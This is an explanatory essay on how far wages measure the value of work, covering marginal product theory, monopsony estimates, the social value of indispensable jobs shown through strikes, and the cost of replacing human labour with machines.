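# Income as a measure of the value of work, and the pricing of human against machine labour

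## What a wage measures, and the assumptions that link it to the value of work

A wage is the price an employer pays for someone's working time. Like other prices, it depends on what buyers will offer and what sellers will accept, and two people in the same building can earn very different hourly wages. Many people take those differences to show how much each person's work is worth. Economic theory gives this view some support, because employers in a competitive market have reason to pay a worker roughly what that worker adds to their revenue. Concluding that a wage also shows what the work is worth to society requires several further assumptions, which are easy to overlook. Automation adds a practical reason to examine them, because a firm choosing between a person and a machine compares the wage with the machine's cost.

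### How a firm decides how many people to hire

Economists call the extra revenue an employer gets from one more hour of a given kind of work its marginal revenue product. A textbook chapter from Boston University (2024) gives a daily example for a razor maker. One worker can make 5 razors a day and two can make 12, so the second worker adds 7. Razors sell for $3 each, so that worker's marginal revenue product is $21. At a daily wage of $12, the firm gains by hiring them. As the firm hires more people, each new worker eventually adds fewer razors than the last. The firm would lose money by hiring a worker who adds fewer than 4 razors a day, because 4 razors sell for $12.

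The same logic covers work that is harder to count. Suppose a hospital pays a cleaning company for each area the company keeps clean, and the going wage for cleaners is $17 an hour. The company sends its first cleaner where the hospital pays most, and works down from there (the figures are invented):

| Cleaner | Area | Extra revenue per hour | Wage | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Operating theatres | $35 | $17 | $18 |
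| 2nd | Wards | $29 | $17 | $12 |
| 3rd | Corridors and waiting rooms | $23 | $17 | $6 |
| 4th | Offices | $17 | $17 | $0 |
| 5th | Car park stairs | $12 | $17 | −$5 |

The company hires four cleaners. It breaks even on the fourth and would lose $5 an hour on a fifth. All four earn $17, including the one in the operating theatres, whose area brings in $35. They earn the same because they are interchangeable, so losing any one of them would cost the company the same amount. If the theatre cleaner quit, the company would move the office cleaner to the theatres, leave the offices dirty, and lose $17 an hour. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), likewise describes the marginal product as the value an employer would lose by employing one person fewer, after subtracting any other costs that the cut would save.

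This does not explain why the going wage is $17, because a single company takes the wage as given and adjusts how many people it hires. If more people looked for cleaning work and the wage fell to $12, the company would hire the fifth cleaner, and the marginal revenue product of cleaning would then be $12 too. Cowen and Tabarrok's economics textbook gives a similar example about janitors at McDonald's. At $32 an hour, the restaurant hires one janitor, who adds $35. It hires a second at $28 and a third at $22, and gives each new janitor less important tasks. Because hiring adjusts to keep the marginal product close to the wage, a match between them does not show that the product determines the wage.

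A wage also depends on what workers will accept. A cleaner who could earn $15 in a warehouse, or who badly needs the hour at home, gives something up by coming to the hospital. The opportunity cost of labour is the value of what a worker would otherwise do with the same hour. Keynes set out the "classical" theory of employment as two postulates. The first, about employers, is that the wage equals the marginal product of labour. The second, about workers, is that the wage is just high enough to attract the last person employed, given every reason that person might have for not working. Keynes accepted the first but rejected the second, arguing that more people would usually take jobs at the existing wage if employers offered them. For those people, the alternative use of the hour is worth less than the wage.

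The social value of work is something else again. It means everything the work adds to people's welfare, whoever receives it and whether or not anyone pays for it. The economist Benjamin Enke (2026), in *Market Prices as a Moral Currency*, gives a compact way to see how far it can sit from the wage. In his model of competitive markets, the social contribution of one more worker in an occupation is

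C = w + v

where *w* is the wage, which equals the market value of what the worker adds, and *v* is the value to other people that no price includes. The term *v* can be negative. A worker whose job pays well and does damage that nobody is charged for has a high *w* and possibly a low *C*.

### Worth, price and desert

When people argue about pay, they tend to merge three questions: what the work is worth to society, what it sells for, and what the worker deserves for doing it.

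John Bates Clark, who did much to establish the theory that wages follow marginal product, argued in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) that free competition tends to give labour "what labor creates". He thought the legitimacy of the economic system depended on this. If workers produced an ample amount and received only part of it, he wrote, all of them would have the right to become revolutionaries. He was therefore using a theory of prices to judge whether workers received what was theirs, though he set aside whether a rule that gives people their product is itself just, calling that a matter of "pure ethics". But his theory measures "what labor creates" at market prices, so even a wage equal to the whole of it shows only what the product sold for.

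In *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a chapter of his 1960 book *The Constitution of Liberty*, Friedrich Hayek distinguished the value of a service from the merit of the person who provides it. He thought markets generally pay for a service according to its value to those who benefit from it. Merit, by which he meant what is praiseworthy in someone's conduct, depends on effort and sacrifice. He mentioned a pianist who reportedly said he would perform even if he had to pay for the privilege. The pianist's performances were of great value to listeners but involved little sacrifice. Hayek thought we want from one another "a maximum of usefulness at a minimum of pain and sacrifice". He added that losing out would be much harder to bear in a society where everyone believed that income proved merit.

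The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *On the Very Idea of a Just Wage*, concedes less to Clark than Hayek did. He denies that marginal product represents a worker's "contribution" in any sense that could support a claim of justice. He borrows the phrase "cockroach idea" for the belief that it does, because the belief keeps returning after people refute it. According to a 2019 summary of his argument on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, when workers of a given skill are plentiful, they are cheap, so employers give them lower-value tasks and they become less productive, even if they are just as skilled and hard-working. The fifth cleaner in the table above, for example, may be as good as the first. Heath thinks wages direct labour to where it is most useful, and he sees no reason to expect them to be fair as well.

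Everyday complaints about pay usually involve all three questions at once. Napoletano's *Desert or Dignity* describes the common intuition that someone who gets meagre pay for highly valuable, gruelling work deserves significantly more. "Meagre" is about price, "valuable" is about worth, and "deserves" is a moral claim that needs its own support, whether from effort, contribution or something else. The labour economist David Green (2026) argues that his field almost never refers to any account of distributive justice and so inadvertently favours particular notions of justice. Economists seem likely to do this when they use "productivity" for both an employer's revenue and a worker's usefulness.

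### From pay to value in five premises

Take a hospital cleaner who earns $17 an hour and a financial analyst who earns $60. Both figures are illustrative. The analyst earns about 3.5 times as much, and someone who reads pay as a measure of worth will conclude that an hour of the analyst's work is worth about 3.5 times as much to society. What would have to be true for that to follow? The argument needs five premises:

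1. Pay equals marginal revenue product.
2. Value at the margin is the value we mean when we talk about what work is worth.
3. Pay makes up for the burdens of the work, and prejudice holds down no group's pay.
4. The price includes all the effects of the work on other people.
5. A dollar stands for the same benefit whoever spends it.

Premise 1 is the one Clark defended. It requires the analyst's employer to gain $60 from one more hour of analysis, and the cleaner's employer to gain $17 from one more hour of cleaning. Clark claimed only that wages tend towards this level when nothing obstructs competition, and Keynes attached a similar condition. Wages can stay below marginal revenue product if an employer can underpay without losing many workers, a power economists call monopsony. The ratio of the two wages is more robust than either wage, because it is wrong only if one employer underpays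 by a larger proportion than the other. If both employers paid 80% of what the work brought in, the true figures would be $75 and $21.25, and the analyst's hour would still come out 3.5 times as high.

Premise 2 is that people who compare the value of two kinds of work have small changes in the amount of each in mind, or should. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*, explain that a market price gives the value of the last unit that people buy, while earlier units are worth more to them. The benefit of the whole quantity is the sum of what buyers would have paid for each unit in turn. In the cleaning example, four cleaners at $17 cost $68 an hour, but together they bring in $104. So the wage bears on what society would gain from one more hour of cleaning, or lose from one hour less. Drèze and Stern (1990), in *Policy Reform, Shadow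 Prices, and Market Prices*, describe a similar limit on the prices they recommend for judging public projects, which measure the social value of small changes but are not adequate for large ones. The premise rules out larger comparisons, such as a world without analysts or a world without cleaners, which someone may have in mind when they say that analysts are worth more than cleaners.

Premise 3 concerns the burden of the work on the worker rather than what the work produces, but it belongs in the argument because the supply of workers helps determine where the margin falls. Suppose cleaning strains people's backs and exposes them to harsh chemicals. If workers know this and have other options, employers must offer extra pay to attract them, which economists call a compensating differential. Workers who lack either the knowledge or the options don't get the extra pay. Prejudice can also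 keep pay down. When employers elsewhere refuse to hire members of some group, more of those people look for cleaning jobs and the wage falls. The company in the table then takes on its fifth cleaner at $12. Premise 1 still holds, because pay equals marginal revenue product, but that figure is lower for a reason unrelated to how useful a clean hospital is.

Premise 4 concerns externalities, the gains or harms to people who are neither buyer nor seller, which Enke's *v* stands for. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a cement plant on the edge of a town. The owners' accounts show whether the plant makes money for them, but an account for society as a whole must also include the neighbours' losses from pollution, the government's gain in tax, and the benefit to workers of any wages above the market rate. The cleaner's externalities would include any infections prevented among people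 who paid nothing for the cleaning, and the analyst's would include any gain or harm to others from a profitable trade. Adding an externality of the same dollar amount to both jobs changes the ratio, unlike underpaying both by the same proportion. If the cleaner's hour brought $10 of unpriced benefit and the analyst's brought none, the ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 2.2. For the two hours to be worth the same, the cleaner's unpriced benefit would have to exceed the analyst's by $43.

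Premise 5 is a different kind of claim from the other four. A buyer's willingness to pay for something depends on the buyer's wealth as well as on the benefit, so adding up dollars measures welfare only if a dollar counts equally whoever receives it. Jenkins and colleagues adopt that as a working rule, though they allow analysts to give extra weight to meeting the basic needs of the poor. Drèze and Stern point out that the rule is itself a value judgement, because it assumes that an extra dollar adds the same amount to social welfare wherever it goes, and they do not find that position attractive. On their account, even perfect competition would not make market prices match social value unless the distribution of income were also the best one by the ethical standard in use. In the example, the two hours would have equal value if a dollar of benefit to the hospital's patients counted 3.5 times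 as much as a dollar of benefit to the analyst's clients.

The figure of 3.5 is justified only if all five premises hold. If one fails, the figure is not necessarily too high, since errors can run in either direction and may partly cancel, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it. None of the premises concerns what anyone deserves, so concluding that the analyst *deserves* 3.5 times the cleaner's pay requires a sixth premise.

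### Why machines make the question practical

A firm can choose between human and machine labour without settling any of this. Machine labour means tasks done by AI systems or robots that a person could otherwise do, and the firm can compare the cost per task of each. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a floor-cleaning robot could cover the hospital's offices for $14 an hour, including power and repairs, and that an AI system could produce an hour's worth of the analyst's work for $20, including computing resources and a person's time to check it. The cleaning company compares $14 with $17, and the analyst's employer compares $20 with $60. Both have a reason to switch, whatever either job is worth, but the analyst's employer has a much stronger one.

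Whether the switch is also good for society depends on what those dollars measure. If the offices end up equally clean, the better method is the one that uses up less of value. The robot's $14 should then reflect the value its parts and power could have produced elsewhere, and the cleaner's $17 should reflect the value of what the cleaner could otherwise have done with the hour. If the cleaner moves straight to other work worth $17, the wage matches the cost to society of using the cleaner's time. If the cleaner can't find another job and values the hour at home at only $5, the wage overstates that cost by $12, and the company has spent $14 on a robot to avoid a $5 cost to society.

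The value of the work has to be counted again when a machine does the job differently from a person. If a cleaning contract pays by floor area, the company loses no money when its robot leaves the corners dirty, but the people who use the building are left with dirtier rooms.

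## Whether workers are paid what they add for their employer

Premise 1, that pay equals marginal revenue product, depends on employers competing for workers. Economists argue that this competition should close any gap between the two, but many estimates suggest that some of the gap remains.

### Why competition should push pay up

Suppose a packer in a warehouse adds $25 an hour to the firm's revenue and earns $20 (the figures in this example are invented). A rival warehouse can offer $21 and still gain $4 an hour. The first employer must then offer more or lose the packer, and the two have reason to keep outbidding each other until the wage reaches $25. Above $25, hiring the packer loses money. Neither employer has to be generous, and the packer doesn't have to be good at negotiating. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, explain that two employers are enough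 if their jobs are identical and they compete by setting wages, because whichever firm offers slightly more gets all the workers.

Clark's theory, which he applied to capital as well as labour, relies on this kind of pressure. Folbre (2016), in *Just deserts?*, explains that Clark was answering Henry George, who held that landowners collected income they had done nothing to earn. Clark argued that competition "without friction" left no surplus to collect or bargain over. The dispute since then has largely been about how much friction there is.

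### How an employer can pay less

The bidding argument assumes that workers will leave for a slightly better offer. The think tank CEPR describes the extreme case, in which a firm that cut pay by a penny would lose its entire workforce. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) summarises three reasons Joan Robinson gave in 1933 why real workers might stay: other jobs may be too far away, workers may like their employer for reasons besides pay, and they may not know what other firms offer.

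Economists measure how strongly workers respond to pay with the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, written here as ε. It is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when the firm raises pay by 1%. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 packers at $20 an hour and ε is 4. To get four more packers, the warehouse has to raise pay by 1%, to $20.20. The four new packers' wages come to $80.80 an hour. Because the warehouse pays everyone the same rate, the 100 existing packers also get 20 cents more each, which adds $20. The four extra packers therefore cost $100.80 an hour, or $25.20 each. For smaller raises, the cost per extra packer approaches $25. If one more packer would bring in $25 an hour, the warehouse has no reason to hire one, even though it pays only $20.

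The general formula comes from the same reasoning. A firm with L workers has revenue R(L) and pays each worker W(L), the wage it needs to attract that many. Leaving other costs aside, it chooses L to maximise

R(L) − W(L) × L

Profit is highest where one more worker adds as much to revenue as to the wage bill:

MRP = W + L × (dW/dL)

MRP is marginal revenue product, and the last term is the cost of the raise for everyone else. From the definition of ε, that term equals W/ε. So MRP = W × (1 + 1/ε), which rearranges to

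W = MRP × ε / (1 + ε)

With an MRP of $25 and an ε of 4, the wage is $25 × 4/5, or $20. Studies report the gap between MRP and the wage in several ways, and the table shows how these measures correspond.

| ε | Wage if MRP is $25 | Wage as a share of MRP | MRP divided by wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.50 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | $16.67 | 67% | 1.50 |
| 4 | $20.00 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 6 | $21.43 | 86% | 1.17 |
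| 9 | $22.50 | 90% | 1.11 |

The warehouse would hire more people if it could offer newcomers higher pay without giving everyone else a raise. Because it pays a single rate, it can't, so it employs fewer people than a competitive firm would, which lowers output as well as pay. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022), in *Labor Market Power*, built a model of the US economy from evidence on how firms changed pay and employment when states changed corporate taxes. In the model, employer power leaves output 20.9% below its efficient level and reduces welfare by 7.6%.

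If the employer lost its power over wages, the packer would earn a little less than $25. The warehouse would hire more packers, each would add slightly less, and the wage would normally settle between $20 and $25.

Large employers get this power from their share of local jobs. In the simplest model that Azar and Marinescu describe, marginal revenue product exceeds the wage by a fraction s/η of the wage, where s is the firm's share of local jobs and η is the elasticity of labour supply to the whole local market. If a hospital employed 40% of an area's nurses and η were 2, the nurses' marginal revenue product would be 20% above their wage. Small employers can have this power too, because workers want different things from a job and take time to find openings.

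### Estimates of the gap

Most estimates of ε come from records of who leaves a job and what it paid. Researchers work out how much less often people leave when pay is higher, and usually assume that higher pay attracts recruits as strongly as it discourages departures. Under that assumption, if 10% more pay reduces departures by 10%, ε is 2.

Sokolova and Sorensen collected 1,320 estimates of ε from 53 studies. The median was 1.68, which by the formula means that employers pay 63% of marginal revenue product. But researchers seem to discard negative estimates, which make little economic sense because they would mean that people join a firm as its pay falls. Some should turn up by chance when the true value is small, so discarding them makes employers look less powerful than they are. The studies also differ a lot in quality. Sokolova and Sorensen therefore predicted what a large, recent,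 widely cited study in a top journal would find if nobody discarded awkward results. They got an ε between 5.7 and 7.2, which puts pay 12% to 15% below marginal revenue product.

That is much closer to Clark's prediction than the median is. Part of the difference comes from trusting top journals, whose estimates of ε run about 3.6 higher than others in the main model. That model's 95% interval for ε is also wide, from 1.75 to 12.51, so the shortfall in pay could be anywhere from 7% to 36%.

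Another method measures how much higher pay is at firms with more workers. It suggests far less employer power, with a median shortfall of about 7%. The labour economist Alan Manning argued that this method overstates how strongly workers respond to pay. If a firm becomes a nicer place to work, it can grow without paying more, and the data then look as though a tiny raise attracted all the new staff. Sokolova and Sorensen found a smaller gap between the methods' results among studies that did more to isolate cause and effect. They see some support for another explanation, that employers have more power over existing staff than over people they are trying to recruit.

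These figures describe the power employers have, but employers may not use all of it. Minimum wages, union contracts and ideas about fairness can all keep pay above the level in the formula. Azar and Marinescu, reviewing a wider set of methods, estimate that ε is typically between 2 and 6. They estimate that without employer power wages would rise by 15% to 50% if nothing else changed, which implies that workers now get between 67 and 87 cents of each dollar they add at the margin.

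A different approach avoids ε and estimates marginal revenue product from factory accounts. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, used confidential census data on American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2014. They estimated how much a plant's output grows when it uses 1% more labour, and compared this with the share of revenue that goes on wages. If the plant had no power over either workers or customers, the two would match. To separate the two kinds of power, they repeated the comparison for materials, assuming that plants can't influence the prices of those materials. Any mismatch there should come only from power over customers.

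Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more labour raises output by 0.27% and wages take 15% of revenue. The ratio for labour is 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8. If 1% more materials raises output by 0.6% and materials take 50% of revenue, the ratio for materials is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so labour's marginal revenue product is 1.5 times the wage.

Yeh and colleagues found an average of 1.53, which means a worker at the average plant gets 65 cents of the last dollar the work brings in. Workers at the typical plant get a larger share. An earlier version of the study (Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh, 2019) reported a median of 1.364, or 73 cents. Those figures leave out health and pension benefits. Counting benefits, using data from 2002 onwards, lowered the median in 16 of 18 industries. In car manufacturing, it fell from 1.37 to 1.08.

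The result depends heavily on assuming that plants buy materials at a given price. In the appendix to the published paper, Yeh and colleagues tried energy instead, and the median fell to 0.618, which would mean that most plants pay workers *more* than they bring in. They give good reasons to prefer materials. Energy is only about 2% of revenue, so small errors have large effects, and big plants seem to get cheaper electricity. If plants also have power over their materials suppliers, the true gap for workers is wider than the estimate. Still, the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

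Its history is uncertain too. Yeh and colleagues found that employer power in manufacturing fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then rose sharply. In *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, Kirov and Traina (2023) also used census data on plants, but found that the ratio of marginal revenue product to wages rose from 1 in 1972 to 2 in 2014. They attribute the rise to faster growth in what workers brought in, not to stagnating wages.

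### Low-paid and high-paid jobs

When comparing pay between jobs, the average gap matters less than whether the gap is wider for some workers than for others. The manufacturing data don't show the widest gaps in the worst-paid jobs. Hershbein and colleagues found the largest median ratios in petroleum refining (2.39) and computers and electronics (2.30), which are not low-wage industries, and the smallest in clothing and leather (1.04). They also compared production workers, a group that includes packers and janitors, with managers and office staff, and found that neither group consistently had the wider gap. It was wider for production workers in papermaking and for managers and office staff in printing.

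Factories are a poor guide to hospitals, restaurants and care homes, however, and other evidence suggests that low-paid workers are more likely to be paid less than they add for their employer. Jäger, Roth and colleagues, in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, asked German workers what they thought they would earn elsewhere and compared the answers with objective benchmarks. People whose pay would change by 10% if they moved expected a change of only 1%. They were treating their own wage as the going rate, so those in low-paying firms underestimated what other firms pay. Workers who were told what similar workers earned corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for job searches and pay negotiations.

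Such ignorance weakens bidding for workers, since a rival's better offer has no effect on workers who don't know about it. Nina Roussille, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *Study finds workers misjudge wage markets* that low-wage firms are therefore under no pressure to raise pay. Using a model in an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and colleagues calculated that at least 10% of jobs, mostly in low-wage firms, would not be viable if workers had correct beliefs.

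Minimum wages are another test of premise 1. If low-paid workers received their full marginal revenue product, a higher legal minimum should put some of them out of work. But a warehouse that pays $20 for work worth $25 to it can pay $22 and still gain from every packer. It may even hire more, because it already has to pay everyone $22 and can attract another worker without raising everyone else's pay. Azar and Marinescu report that many studies find no loss of jobs after the minimum rises, and that employment can grow where employers have the most power. These findings are difficult to explain if premise 1 holds exactly for the lowest-paid workers.

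The evidence on women is weaker. Sokolova and Sorensen's best estimates put women's pay 14.3% below marginal revenue product and men's 10.7% below, but the difference is not statistically significant. Some of their results also suggest that employers have more power over nurses and teachers, who often have few possible employers nearby, than over other workers.

### Worker rents

Workers can get part of the surplus that friction creates. If the packer on $20 an hour could get only $17 in the next best job, the other $3 is a worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. The packer's marginal revenue product is $25, so a worker can earn a rent and still be paid less than they bring in. Of the $8 between $17 and $25, the packer gets $3 and the warehouse gets $5.

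Pay tends to rise slightly when a firm and its workers have more surplus to divide. Hershbein and colleagues cite an estimate by Card, Devicienti and Maida that pay rises by about 0.4% when this surplus grows by 10%. People may also stay in a job partly for reasons other than the wage. Jäger, Roth and colleagues found in *Worker Beliefs About Rents and Outside Options* (2021) that German workers valued their current job over the alternative by an average of 14% of salary. All of that came from features of the job other than pay, because workers did not believe that their current firm paid them a premium.

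Rents can in principle raise workers' pay above their marginal revenue product. Pay was above it in about 11% of the observations in the factory data. Yeh and colleagues think that errors in the data could explain many of these cases, since pay was only slightly higher in most of them, but in others workers may have bargained for a share of profits. The ratio of marginal revenue product to pay was about 7.5% lower at plants in more heavily unionised industries and states, though this estimate is imprecise.

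Among the highest-paid workers, Folbre points to chief executives who influence how their own salaries are set, and to doctors and lawyers, who defend licensing rules that protect them from competition. An executive who helps to set the salary may get more than the company gains from the work, which would contradict premise 1. Licensing makes doctors scarce, so the last hour of a doctor's time goes to something more valuable, and marginal revenue product rises along with pay. Premise 1 can therefore still hold for doctors even if the rules inflate their pay. Rents also matter for machine labour, because a firm can save the rent by automating the job.

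### Work done in teams

All of this assumes that a worker has a marginal revenue product to measure. Suppose an operation earns a hospital $10,000 and can't go ahead unless a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse are all present. Each therefore adds $10,000, and the hospital would have to pay $30,000 in total to give all three what they add.

A defender of Clark can reply that hospitals don't hire for one operation, and that one more nurse would let a large hospital carry out a definite number of extra operations a year. But that number applies to nurses as a group, given the hospital's current mix of staff, and doesn't show what a particular nurse contributed to a particular operation. Folbre argues that the theory relies on largely untestable assumptions because so much production is collaborative. The factory studies avoid this problem by treating a plant's workforce as one or two kinds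 of labour. They can test whether a group is paid roughly what it adds, but they don't settle how the people within it should divide the money.

### How much of low pay is bargaining power

Defenders of the competitive view can accept most of this evidence and still say the gaps are modest. Sokolova and Sorensen's preferred figure is a shortfall of 12% to 15%, and counting benefits brings pay at many factories fairly close to marginal revenue product. Over long periods, pay and productivity have also grown at similar rates. Folbre reports that Gregory Mankiw's textbook gives average growth in the United States from 1959 to 2009 as 1.9% a year for wages and 2.1% for output per hour.

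Folbre replies that the two trends began to diverge in 1971, which a fifty-year average conceals. She argues that bargaining power explains much of what textbooks attribute to productivity. Pay depends on what workers can fall back on if they refuse an offer, which is affected by class, race, gender and citizenship. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer make a related argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024). They blame slow wage growth on policy decisions that weakened workers, including those behind the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, and think technology contributed little.

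The bargaining view persuasively explains where pay falls between $17 and $25, but it has more trouble explaining why another job's range is far higher. It also doesn't fit the timing well. Banerjee (2022), in *Measuring Employers' Market Power*, notes that labour's share of manufacturing revenue fell steadily from the late 1970s, including the decades when Yeh and colleagues found employer power declining. Bargaining power can also reduce pay without making premise 1 false, as it does when employers shut a group out of better jobs.

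Suppose the analyst on $60 an hour is paid their full marginal revenue product and the cleaner on $17 is paid 15% less than theirs. The cleaner's hour then brings in $20, so the analyst's hour brings in 3 times as much, compared with a wage ratio of 3.5. If the cleaner is paid only 65% of marginal revenue product, as at the average factory, the analyst's hour brings in 2.3 times as much. For the two hours to bring in the same revenue, the cleaner would have to be paid 28% of marginal revenue product, which requires an ε of about 0.4. Few economists would defend a figure that low for cleaners in general. The wage ratio could also understate the difference in revenue, since the factory data give no reason to assume that well-paid workers receive a larger share of what they bring in.

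Premise 1 is therefore a fair approximation for people who have several similar employers within reach and know what they pay. It is least reliable for workers in low-wage firms who underestimate their alternatives, workers with one dominant local employer, and executives who help set their own pay. For most low-paid workers, underpayment of the size researchers have measured matters a great deal to a household, but is too small to explain most of the gap between their wages and an analyst's.

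## Why indispensable work can be cheap

A city could pay its refuse collectors the full marginal value of their work and still pay them little. One more hour of collection in a city that already has plenty is worth far less than the first hour in a city that has none. According to Premise 2, when people ask what a kind of work is worth, they mean, or should mean, the value of one more hour of it.

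### Water, diamonds and refuse

In 1776 Adam Smith observed that water costs almost nothing, though nobody can live without it, while diamonds have few uses and cost a great deal. Economists later explained this by distinguishing the value of all the water from the value of one more litre. The first few litres a day keep a person alive, but the hundredth might go on the lawn, and a household will pay only what a greener lawn is worth to it. Since every litre is the same, a seller can't charge more for the ones that save lives. Diamonds are scarce enough that even the last one sold goes to somebody who will pay a lot for it.

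Labour works in a similar way. Imagine a town with sixty refuse collectors and sixty financial analysts, where premise 1 holds, so everyone earns what the last person hired in their occupation adds. The first ten collectors clear hospital waste and rotting food, which would otherwise spread disease. The last ten give each street a second weekly collection. All the figures are invented.

| | Value of each collector's hour | Value of each analyst's hour |
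|---|---|---|
| First ten | $400 | $90 |
| Second ten | $150 | $84 |
| Third ten | $80 | $78 |
| Fourth ten | $45 | $72 |
| Fifth ten | $28 | $66 |
| Sixth ten | $20 | $60 |
| **All sixty, per hour** | **$7,230** | **$4,500** |
| **Wage bill, per hour** | **$1,200** | **$3,600** |

An analyst earns three times as much as a collector, but the collectors' work as a whole is worth 1.6 times as much as the analysts'. Refuse collection is worth $6,030 an hour more than its wage bill, and this surplus goes to the residents, who pay much less for a clean town than they would be willing to pay. The analysts' clients gain only $900 an hour. Nobody is underpaying the collectors in the sense used in the last section.

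Suppose a third of the collectors leave and nobody replaces them. The town gives up its least valuable rounds and loses $480 an hour, less than 7% of the total. But the last hour of collection is now worth $45, so if employers compete for the forty collectors who remain, their pay rises from $20 to $45 an hour for the same work. The wage bill rises by half, to $1,800 an hour, for a worse service. If a third of the analysts left instead, the pay of those who stayed would rise only from $60 to $72, because an hour of analysis loses value more slowly as the town gets more of it.

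The collectors' raise depends on nobody else wanting the job. If twenty other people in the town would collect refuse for $20 an hour, the town hires them and pay does not rise.

*Why Garbage Men Don't Make As Much as Bankers* (2016), published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, uses this point to defend the pay gap. It argues that few residents would notice if one of their garbage collectors were replaced, whereas a financial trader may have skills that are very hard to replace. This explains the difference in pay well, but it is a weaker argument about worth, because how easily an employer can replace someone depends on how many other people can do the job. If a quick course could turn anyone into a competent trader, traders' pay would collapse even though their clients would be served no worse than before.

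FEE also denies that a profession has any "real value" beyond what people will pay. Yet it concedes that people would pay a great deal to restore refuse collection if it suddenly disappeared. That amount is a value for the whole occupation by FEE's own measure, and it is far above the wage bill.

### Strikes as tests

Wages can't reveal what a whole occupation contributes. Strikes come closer, because they withdraw a large share of the work at once.

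In February 1968, about 10,000 New York refuse collectors went on strike. They had rejected a raise of $400, or about 5%, and wanted $600, according to the local history site Untapped Cities. The Memphis Public Library reports that about 99% of those due on shift stayed away. Time's *New York Fragrant Days in Fun City* describes the strike as a nuisance at first. By the end of the following week, nearly 100,000 tons of refuse lay on pavements and in doorways, rats were feeding on it, and health officials had declared the city's first general health emergency since a polio epidemic in 1931. The strike lasted nine days and ended when the state took control of the sanitation department, according to the Memphis Public Library's *New York Strike Ends!*.

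The two sides were $200 a year apart for each worker, which for 10,000 workers comes to $2 million, or 25 cents for each of the city's 8 million residents. Most residents would surely have paid more than that to be rid of the rubbish. But the strike only shows what happens when almost every collector stops, not what the city would have lost with 1% fewer, which is what bears on the wage. It also doesn't show that these particular workers were irreplaceable, since nine days is very little time to recruit and train a new workforce.

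A recent strike in Birmingham, England, lasted much longer. About 350 refuse workers walked out on 11 March 2025, and Resource's *Tipping point* (2026) reports that more than 17,000 tonnes of waste lay on the streets at the peak and that pest controllers had 60% more callouts. The council declared a major incident on 31 March, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, but more than a year passed before the two sides revived a settlement in April 2026. Because the council could hold out that long, it seems the city found ways to cope. But the strike's length doesn't show that residents lost little, because they weren't the ones negotiating.

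The Irish bank strike of 1970 seems to show the opposite. The main banks, which held about 60% of deposits, closed at the start of May and reopened in mid-November. *Money and Credit* (Krueger, 2018) reports that retail sales were significantly below trend in only two of seven months, and that the national industry confederation heard of no firm that had to stop production. People paid one another with cheques that nobody could yet cash. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes a publican near Dublin who held thousands of pounds' worth and wasn't worried, because he took them only from regulars.

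The Irish case is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that a country can manage six months without bankers when a city can't manage nine days without refuse collectors. Some banks stayed open, and their deposits rose by 70%. More importantly, the cheques were drawn on the closed banks and had value only because everyone expected those banks to reopen. Much of the clerks' work was therefore postponed, and they needed until February 1971 to clear the backlog. Krueger argues that the arrangement couldn't have lasted much longer, because everyone who accepted cheques was taking on more and more risk. About 60% of the retailers surveyed were either unsure how far they would have kept accepting cheques or would have done so only for a limited time.

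Norman and Zimmerman report that, to cope, 60% of firms also had to divert staff to handle payments. A builder with ten employees said he would have been hiring thirty if he hadn't spent half of each week looking for cash to pay wages.

An earlier strike, in 1966, shut the main Irish banks for three months. In *Banks and the Economy*, Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026) found two forecasts made before the strike, which predicted that national output would grow by 3.5% and 3.8% that year, but it grew by only 0.8%. The banks may not account for the whole shortfall, because there were other problems that year, including a British seamen's strike. But Horgan and colleagues object that "surviving" was a low bar for a booming economy. Both Irish strikes are also poor evidence about the analyst in the example, since the strikers ran payments, deposits and loans.

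### Nurses and their replacements

Hospital strikes provide the best measurements, because researchers can count deaths. The result wasn't obvious in advance, since American regions that treat patients more intensively don't seem to get better results. Losing some care might therefore have done little harm, which would mean that hospital care has enormous total value but very little value at the margin.

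*Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) found that deaths in hospital were 18.3% higher, and readmissions within 30 days 5.7% higher, among patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State. An earlier version (Gruber and Kleiner, 2010) covers 50 strikes between 1983 and 2004 and compares each hospital during its strike with the same hospital at other times and with other hospitals in the region. In that version the increase in deaths was 19.4%, equivalent to 138 extra deaths among 38,228 patients, or one for every 277 admitted.

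Patients admitted during the strikes were similar in age, illness and income to those admitted at other times, so the increase probably didn't arise because only the sickest went to hospital. Nor did results improve at nearby hospitals, as one would expect if they had taken the healthier patients. The increase was also concentrated among patients who needed the most nursing. However, the data cover only deaths in hospital, so some of the patients might have died soon afterwards anyway.

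In 13 of the strikes, newspapers reported that the hospital had hired temporary nurses. Those hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, while admissions at the others fell by more than half. Yet death rates rose by 0.31 percentage points at hospitals with replacements and 0.35 at those without. Patients also stayed about as long and had about as many procedures as usual, and Gruber and Kleiner conclude that they received worse care rather than less care. Hospitals could fill the nurses' posts, but the temporary nurses evidently could not do the work as well, at least within a few weeks.

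The effect of a strike seems to depend on who replaces the strikers. Gruber and Kleiner cite a strike by junior doctors in a Spanish emergency department, where senior doctors took over. The hospital ordered fewer tests, and neither deaths nor readmissions changed significantly. The senior doctors presumably had other work to do, so this result doesn't show that junior doctors contribute nothing.

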